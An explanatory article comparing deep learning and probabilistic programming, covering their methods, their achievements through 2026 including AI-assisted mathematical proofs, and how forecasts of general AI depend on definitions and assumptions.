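# Deep learning, probabilistic programming and the timing of general AI

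## What the two methods are and what counts as general AI

Deep learning and probabilistic programming are two approaches to building computer systems that learn and draw conclusions from data. Deep learning adjusts the numbers inside a large network until the network's outputs are good. ChatGPT and its rivals are all built with it. In probabilistic programming, a person (or a search procedure) writes a program that uses random choices to describe how the data might have come about, and a computer then infers from the data which choices probably produced them. Artificial general intelligence, usually shortened to AGI or general AI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they are forecasting different things.

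### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is, in effect, a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through many layers of simple units, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed, simple function to the sum. A large network has billions of weights. Before training they are random, so the outputs are useless.

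Training compares the outputs with the right answers for a batch of examples and condenses the error into one number, the loss. The computer then calculates, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. These slopes together make up the gradient, and each weight takes a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Repeating this over many batches is gradient descent. Nobody programs in a description of a cat. Whatever the network learns about cats is stored in its weights, usually in a form that people cannot easily read.

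A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is high wherever the piece that came next had a low probability. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Engineers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, in part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic test scores the attempts, and the computer changes the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. This requires some way to tell success from failure, and for much human work no cheap and reliable test exists.

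### A probabilistic program, with one coin

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition that adds just two operations to ordinary programming. A probabilistic program can draw values at random, and it can condition on an observation, which means keeping only the runs of the program that agree with that observation.

Suppose a jar holds mostly fair coins, but one coin in ten has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin, flips it five times and gets five heads. The program is short:

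```
two_headed = true with probability 0.1, otherwise false
chance_of_heads = 1 if two_headed, otherwise 0.5
flip five times with chance_of_heads
observe: all five are heads
return two_headed
```

The 0.1 in the first line is the prior, the probability of a two-headed coin before any flips. The likelihood is the probability of the observation given each kind of coin: 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2⁵, or 1/32, for the fair one. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability after the flips:

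0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/32) ≈ 0.78

Counting gives the same result. In 10,000 runs of the program without the observation, about 1,000 would draw the two-headed coin, and all of these would give five heads. About 9,000 would draw a fair coin, and about 281 of these would give five heads. Discarding every run without five heads leaves about 1,281, of which 1,000, or 78%, involve the two-headed coin. Working back from the observation to the program's hidden choices is called inference. The posterior also gives a probability of 0.89 that the sixth flip comes up heads. Later flips can change the posterior, and a single tail would reduce the probability of a two-headed coin to zero.

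With two kinds of coin the sum has two terms, but real models have vastly more possibilities, which makes inference the hard part. Van de Meent and colleagues illustrate this with Captchas, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. Their program draws a string at random and renders it as a noisy image. Conditioning on a particular image gives a probability for each string that could have produced it. Where the noise hides a letter, the posterior is split, for example between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY". The time needed to add up the probabilities of all possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so practical systems approximate the answer.

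Deep learning gets most of its structure from data, whereas a probabilistic program starts with its structure in place. To read Captchas with a neural network, engineers would collect a very large number of them, label each by hand and train the network to turn images into text. A probabilistic programmer doesn't need this collection, but does need to know how Captchas are made and write that down as a program. This is easy for Captchas, but nobody knows how to write a program for what makes an argument persuasive or a joke funny, even though examples of both are plentiful.

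The two methods overlap. In program induction, a computer searches for the program itself, so the program's structure also comes from examples. A probabilistic program can also contain a neural network, and van de Meent and colleagues end their textbook by pointing towards closer integration of the two methods.

### What forecasters mean by general AI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, independently coined the term in 2001 as a book title.

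Some current definitions of general AI are based on work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it "most" is. Other definitions are based on mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and adapts psychological tests to measure them. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and the newer GPT-5 scored 57%, with an especially poor result for storing long-term memories. A single percentage can mislead, because strength in one ability may not make up for the lack of another. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose a profile of ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition, that compares a system's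 performance in each with that of a broad sample of adults. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some everyday tasks that most people can do.

The longest-running surveys of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, do not use the term AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labor, which exists once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their text, are wrong to describe full automation of labor as requiring deployment in the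 economy.

In the latest round, respondents place HLMI in 2042 and full automation of labor in 2098, as Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive close together. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and do not know the reason. They suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption despite being told not to, or thought of physical work only when the question named occupations.

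The meaning of HLMI has changed. A decade ago, it was defined as a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than beating workers at everything. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) showed how much such a definition leaves unspecified. It could require the machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone worried about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI could need only a handful of occupations, such as AI research and computer security, at any price. Each definition gives a different date, so people can disagree about timing even when they agree about the technology.

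Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the concept to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They separate three moments that forecasters often conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when organisations put it to use; and when its effects show up in productivity, employment or security. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

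The superhuman AI researcher (SAR), by contrast, is a deliberately narrow milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The group cares about this point because such a system could speed up the development of its successors. A broader milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), comes later in the group's model and requires AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

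Two imaginary systems show the differences. The "researcher" does AI research better than the best human team but is bad at dealing with people and has large gaps in its memory. The "generalist" matches an ordinary well-educated adult at every kind of thinking and costs little to run. Neither can control a robot.

| Milestone | Researcher | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Yes | No |
| AGI, as the abilities of a well-educated adult | No | Yes |
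| TED-AI | No | No |
| HLMI or full automation of labor | No | No |
| Transformative AI | Only if its research leads to something wider | Possibly, once many firms use it |

The definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard, because the researcher and the generalist each pass a test that the other fails. Actual forecasting questions have the same problem. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a much-quoted AGI question with four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question as both too strict and too lax, because a system that could do most remote jobs might fail it for lack of robotic skill, while a system that passed might still be unable to finish long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

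### How to read a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. The number people quote from it is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff. Reporting this as "2032" would leave out the 10% chance that it was less than two years away and the 10% chance that it was about sixty years away or more. Within a year the forecast had moved earlier. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought that the SAR, which their model places after automated coding, would probably arrive in 2027.

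Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and notes that earlier editions were unclear about this. A reader who expects governments to slow the companies down could accept its estimates and still expect a later date.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the other half in what years it would reach certain probabilities. The date at which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing was 34 years away for those given years and 17 for those given probabilities.

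"AGI by 2030" therefore conveys very little on its own. It could mean a 20% chance or a 90% chance, and the event could be a research tool inside one company or an upheaval in the world economy. Stating the event and the probability makes real disagreements easier to see, and some are modest. For example, Lifland and colleagues think an SAR in 2027 is likely, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance a little below 50%.

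A decade of progress in deep learning and probabilistic programming should change one's probability for each date by the same logic as in the coin example. Five heads raised the probability of a two-headed coin from 10% to 78% because they were 32 times as likely with that coin as with a fair one. Similarly, a new record on a mathematics test should make one expect general AI sooner only to the extent that the record was more likely if general AI is near than if it is far off. An impressive result that one would expect in either case should hardly change the forecast. Unlike the likelihoods for coins, which are known exactly, those for AI have to be judged, and people judge them very differently.

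Some people expect deep learning to reach general AI within a few years, through more computing power, better training and increasing use of AI to develop AI. Others think present neural networks lack something essential, perhaps the explicit models of the world that probabilistic programs contain, and that rapid progress without it is weak evidence of how far away general AI is. Still others expect capabilities to keep growing quickly but think how fast society changes will depend on organisations, laws and markets, which take far longer to change than the technology.

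## What deep learning has achieved since 2012, and how

Deep learning has advanced since 2012 through a few changes in method. Researchers kept the core procedure, gradient descent, but applied it to larger networks and to new kinds of feedback: labels on photographs, then wins and losses in games, then the next word of a text, and recently answers that a computer can check. Current systems still rely on the methods that produced the results from before 2025.

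### Photographs and games, 2012 to 2016

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that served in the early 2010s as the field's main contest. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error was the share of photographs whose correct category did not appear among its five best guesses. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, lists the best result for each year:

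| Year | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.77% |
| 2012 | 15.31% |
| 2013 | 11.20% |
| 2014 | 6.66% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |

The drop in 2012 came from a deep convolutional network entered by Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. Each unit in such a network takes its input from a small patch of the image, and units across the whole image share the same weights. A detector for a slanted edge therefore works anywhere in the image, and there are far fewer weights to learn. Later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects. The group trained the network on graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many multiplications at once. By 2015 the winning networks had many more layers. They used shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, to keep the gradient from fading as it passed back through the layers. Human error on the same test is usually given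 as 5.1%.

In January 2017 the blogger srconstantin wrote that progress on ImageNet was levelling off, then added a correction. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in raw score had to shrink. Proportional progress hadn't slowed, since the error in the table fell by between 27% and 46% every year. Many later tests of AI have had the same problem, because scores near the maximum are a poor measure of how fast systems are improving.

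Arcade games don't come with labels for the right moves, but the score shows how well the player is doing. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, used reinforcement learning to train networks that chose joystick moves from the pixels of Atari games. On many games, they outscored a professional human tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the trained system found the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. But srconstantin noted that its paddle jerked about in ways that made no sense for a player who understood that a ball bounces off at the angle it arrives.

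AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined learning with search. One network proposed promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search procedure then played out possible continuations, focusing on moves the first network rated highly and using the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

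Part of that victory came from hardware. Elo ratings measure the strength of chess and Go players, and a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. Figures from the AlphaGo team, which srconstantin took from the researcher Miles Brundage, show that multiplying the hardware by a given factor added a roughly constant number of Elo points, or fewer. Exponential growth in computing power produced steady progress, and faster progress required better algorithms.

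### Predicting text

At the time, deep learning had achieved least in language. srconstantin found no clear sign that neural networks had beaten the existing trend in question answering or paraphrase recognition, and wondered whether the algorithms of the time might be unable to work with concepts and symbols. Shakirov was more optimistic. He argued in 2016 that a network which predicted words well enough would have to write coherent stories and answer with common sense, because any inconsistency in its text would mean that it had given too much probability to an unsuitable word. He thought this might happen within the year, but it took longer and required a new design.

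Researchers at Google published that design, the transformer, in 2017. Earlier language networks had processed text in order, compressing everything they had read into a memory of fixed size. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier part of the text. It splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and represents every token as a list of numbers. In each layer it computes three more lists per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the matches into percentages that add up to 100, and adds the values, weighted by those percentages, to the token's own list. In "The bottle fell on the plate and it broke", the query for "it" might match the keys for "bottle" and "plate", adding information about both to the list for "it". Gradient descent produces these matches without anyone specifying them, by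 finding weights for the queries and keys that make the next token easier to predict. During training a transformer also predicts every token of a passage in parallel, which suits GPUs and made much larger networks practical.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, describes the progress of four models that OpenAI first trained to predict text. GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. GPT-3.5 (2022) could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 (2023) could make good use of written-out reasoning.

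### What the scaling law predicts

By the time of GPT-3, researchers had noticed that a network's loss falls in a regular way as the network and its training data grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), contains the best-known formula, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* takes as its starting point:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on text that the network did not train on. N is the number of parameters, essentially the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. A/Nᵃ is the additional loss due to the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is that due to limited data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many networks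 of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting the formula to the measured losses.

The exponents a and b determine how much N and D must grow to shrink each term. Since a is near 0.34, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the size term by 1/2^0.34, or 0.79, a reduction of only 21%. Halving the term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. The data term shrinks at a similar rate as D grows. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with N times D, so if b were also 0.34, halving both terms would take about 60 times as much.

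Steady growth should therefore bring smaller and smaller gains, and the loss curve should flatten. Suppose the size term starts at 0.4 and a company makes its networks eight times larger every year. The term falls to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, while E stays the same. The improvement is 0.2 in the first year but only 0.05 in the third, even though the network is by then hundreds of times its original size.

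The company can get round this either by increasing its computing power at an accelerating rate or by improving the training method. The fitted constants apply only to one training method, so a better network design or better data can give a lower loss for the same N and D. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months.

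The formula predicts only the loss, L. One could not infer from any value of L that GPT-3 would learn from examples in its input, or that GPT-4 would reason usefully in writing. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Reasoning and checkable answers

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from two methods that work together after pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text.

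The first is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 408, the model might write sixteen solutions, and a simple program compares the last line of each with 408. Training then makes the token sequences in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write a reference solution or read the attempts, so the process can run over a huge number of problems. Solutions in which the model tries an alternative or rechecks a step are correct more often, so training makes these habits more common.

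These habits require the second method, longer reasoning at the time of use. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so when it has to answer a hard question at once, it can use only that much. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each step becomes part of the input for the next, and the total calculation grows with the length of the text. A user who wants a better answer can therefore have the model reason for longer, without anyone training a new model.

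OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gives an idea of how much reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 and the older GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 149 and 127, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The comparison holds the quality of text prediction nearly constant, but it can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer reasoning, since o3 had both.

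Broader benchmark trends fit this account. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR, also sped up that year, by 40%. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the companies were changing many things at once, but together with the o3 comparison it makes a good case.

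### The sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining then started to improve again. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. It reports this loss as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results in 2026 about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

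Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, one would have expected the decline to slow, because each further gain takes more compute.

The flattening depends on an unchanged recipe and steady growth, and OpenAI seems to have had neither. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. More specifically, gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that for two years OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power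 it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around March 2026, when the curve bends, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

The numbers are compatible with a catch-up of this sort. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of the fall from 0.99 to 0.76, and it took about a year at most. The slow rate up to 2026 is therefore an average of one quick improvement and a long stall. Over the full period of about four years, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, well below the recent pace but well above the earlier one. If gw is right, progress should slow once the backlog runs out, though it might not if better methods keep arriving, perhaps with AI's help. A few months of data after the bend aren't enough to tell which will happen.

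There are some doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per token even when the model is no worse, and part of the stall may not be real. A change made in 2024 would less easily explain a sharp fall in 2026. In one comparison from outside OpenAI, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

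Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning and, by OpenAI's own account, the large gains from chains of thought. Pachocki connects the wave of mathematical results with the drop in loss to 0.76. Mowshowitz replies that everything about the models was improving at the time, so the timing does not show that the lower loss caused the results.

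### Mathematics in 2026

Recent results in mathematics are the clearest sign of what deep learning can do as of December 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. At that point, only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. Within six months, AI had helped to solve two more.

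The first was the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how a fluid moves, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

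An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or search a library of papers. Other software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. In a team, many copies of the model try different approaches at the same time and share what they find. This is another way to use more computing power on a single problem, besides writing a longer chain of thought, which follows one approach at a time.

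The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who deserves credit and how much the agents found on their own, and it does not affect whether the proof is correct. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of blowup with no outside force, which they produced with heavy use of AI.

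OpenAI's release of October 6, which came in between, is better evidence of breadth. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. For most of the problems, the model produced nothing that OpenAI chose to release, but it succeeded on hundreds of research questions without a person steering it.

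Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. For now, people have to check the rest. Lean can't determine whether a theorem is new or important.

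One of the October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both concern the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The Riemann hypothesis is that the function's zeros, the values of s where it equals zero, all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

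Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the second Navier–Stokes result. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. No person could read that, so everything depended on the checking. Within a day the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, had certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they did:

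1. They used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement, so the code could not have proved something subtly different.
4. Several separate checking programs, written by different people in different languages, went through the raw proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

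Whether the proof contains a deep new idea is still unclear. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, thought that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he found the full proof completely different and several orders of magnitude more shocking. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But according to Understanding AI, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, for months. Others are still working through it. If it is correct, people were able to solve the problem without AI at about the same time.

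### Why checking and computing power go together

In all of these achievements, a quick procedure could separate good outputs from bad ones. ImageNet had labels, Go has a winner, every text includes its own next word, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning both need a signal of this kind to train a network. Checking is just as valuable after training, because it makes it possible to get more reliable results by using more computing power. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a thousand, and the attempts are independent, 3,000 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success, which the checker will find. OpenAI could therefore spend what were reportedly millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem without knowing which of its agents would be right. On a task without a checker, somebody would still have to work out which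 of the 3,000 answers to believe.

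## What probabilistic programming has achieved, and what limits it

Probabilistic programming has become a standard tool in statistics and parts of science, and in 2015 researchers used it in a striking demonstration of learning from a single example. It has not led to a general-purpose AI system, and the leading AI models of December 2026 are all neural networks. Inference is slow, and until recently people had to write every probabilistic model themselves. Language models can now do much of this work, so researchers increasingly combine them with probabilistic programming.

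The main languages differ mostly in how they do inference, as a small example shows. The task is to infer θ, a coin's chance of heads, from ten flips in which only the second and tenth came up heads. Before the flips, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A formula gives the exact posterior in this case, with a mean of 0.25, so it is easy to check whether a method works.

### Rejection sampling and Church

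The simplest method, rejection sampling, is the one behind the counting argument for the jar of coins. The computer draws θ at random, simulates ten flips, and keeps θ only if the simulated flips match the observed ones exactly. The values it keeps are a sample from the posterior. About one run in 495 matches. Comparing only the number of heads would produce samples from the same posterior and match in one run in 11, but somebody has to notice that the order doesn't matter.

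The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of observations. Even if the program has the right coin, a fair one, it produces a given sequence of 20 flips with a probability of 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the computer needs about a million runs for each sample it accepts. With 30 flips it needs about a billion, and an ordinary data set has thousands of observations.

In *Church* (2012, first presented in 2008), Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues extended the programming language Lisp with random choices and an operation called query, which does inference on any program. Query can be written in about five lines of Church using rejection sampling. One example infers from wet grass whether it rained or the sprinkler ran. Another plans moves in a game where a player who advances on a red light risks going back to the start. It conditions on the player winning and infers the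 first move. The closer the player is to the finishing line, the less often that move is to advance on red, because the player has more to lose.

Church programs can also treat other programs as data, so a model can include another person's reasoning or a search over possible programs. Such a search makes program induction possible in principle, but Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that their implementation was too slow for typical machine learning.

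### Markov chain Monte Carlo and Stan

Rejection sampling wastes most of its work on simulating data that are already known. Usually the computer can calculate the probability of the observed data instead. For two heads and eight tails in a given order, it is θ²(1 − θ)⁸. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses such calculations to wander through the possible values of θ:

1. Start anywhere, say at θ = 0.5, where the probability of the data is 0.00098.
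2. Propose a random change, say to 0.3, where the probability is 0.0052.
3. Accept the change if it makes the data more probable. If it makes them less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two numbers. A proposal to go back from 0.3 to 0.5 would succeed 19% of the time.
4. Record the current value and repeat.

In the long run, the walk visits each region of values in proportion to its posterior probability. No run has to match the data by luck. But successive values resemble each other, so 1,000 steps give less information than 1,000 independent samples.

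Goodman and colleagues applied the same idea to whole runs of a program. Their algorithm changes one random choice, reruns whatever depends on it, and accepts or rejects the result. The algorithm can get stuck. Suppose a program infers the size and distance of a ball from a photograph. A small ball nearby looks the same as a large one far away, but changing only the size or only the distance produces an image that doesn't match the photograph, so the algorithm has to move from one explanation to the other in tiny steps.

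Stan, a language for statisticians, changes all the quantities at once. Its main method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, borrows from physics (Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, *Stan*, 2017). It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. The computer gives the ball a random push, simulates how it rolls, and proposes a point along its path, often far from the start. The simulation uses the slope of the surface in every direction, which is a gradient like the one in deep learning. On data equivalent to the ten coin flips, a run of 2,000 steps took 0.03 seconds. Four such runs gave as much information as 1,776 independent samples, and the estimated mean was 0.25.

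Stan relies on slopes, which only continuously varying quantities have. It can infer a chance of heads or the effect of a drug, but it can't sample a yes-or-no choice such as whether a coin has two heads. Users have to add up the probabilities of the discrete possibilities in their own code. Stan is also unsuitable for programs in which one random choice determines which others exist. It gave up much of Church's range for speed and reliability, and this compromise attracted many users.

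### Sequential Monte Carlo and Anglican

Sequential Monte Carlo processes observations one at a time. The computer runs many copies of the program, called particles, and pauses them at each observation. It weights each copy by the probability it assigned to that observation, then draws a new set of copies in proportion to the weights, which usually drops the copies with low weights and duplicates those with high weights.

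In the example of the 20 fair flips, about 500 of 1,000 copies match the first flip. The computer duplicates these until there are 1,000 again, simulates the second flip, and so on. After 20 rounds, or 20,000 simulated flips, it has 1,000 matching runs. Rejection sampling would need about a billion runs to get as many.

Sequential Monte Carlo improves on rejection only if the program compares the flips with the data as it runs, rather than all at the end. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) advises users of Anglican, a language in the tradition of Church, to interleave random choices and observations as much as possible. Sequential Monte Carlo also copes badly with a quantity that the program draws once at the start, such as θ. Resampling copies existing values of θ but never creates new ones, so after many observations nearly all the particles share the same few values.

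Wood, van de Meent and Mansinghka (2015), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference*, deal with this in Anglican by putting sequential Monte Carlo inside MCMC. Each sweep runs a set of particles through the whole program and includes one complete run from the previous sweep. A sweep can change many choices together, which in their experiments could be more efficient than changing one at a time. The drawback is that the method needs many particles, each of which is a full run of the program.

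### Variational inference and Pyro

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, for example bell curves with an adjustable centre and width, and the computer looks for the member closest to the posterior. It can do this without knowing the posterior, because of an identity:

log p(x) = average of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + distance from q to the posterior

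Here x is the data, z stands for the program's hidden choices, q is the simple distribution, and the average is over values of z drawn from q. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the average must reduce the distance by the same amount. A computer can estimate the average and improve it by gradient descent.

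Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Pyro*, built a language around this method on top of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. A Pyro user writes two programs, the model and a "guide" that defines q. The guide can contain a neural network that takes in the data and outputs a guess at the hidden choices. Once trained, the network makes such a guess for new data almost immediately. Pyro can also learn from data in small batches and run on graphics processors, which Church could not. In one test, a training step took 6.8 milliseconds in Pyro and 3.8 in plain PyTorch. With larger networks the figures were 10.1 and 7.7, so the extra machinery takes up a smaller share of the time as models grow.

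The speed comes with a loss of accuracy. For a Captcha that could read either "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY", a simple q may assign almost all the probability to one reading. More training won't help if no distribution in the chosen family can represent both.

### DARPA's programme, Picture and Gen

In 2013 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning. DARPA wanted to enable many more people to build machine learning applications, and to make experts far more productive, by letting them describe a problem and leave the inference to the software. The programme helped fund several of the languages and algorithms of the time. *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling for Probabilistic Programs* (2015), which improved the method in Anglican, and *Venture* (Mansinghka, Selsam and Perov, 2014) both acknowledge its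 support.

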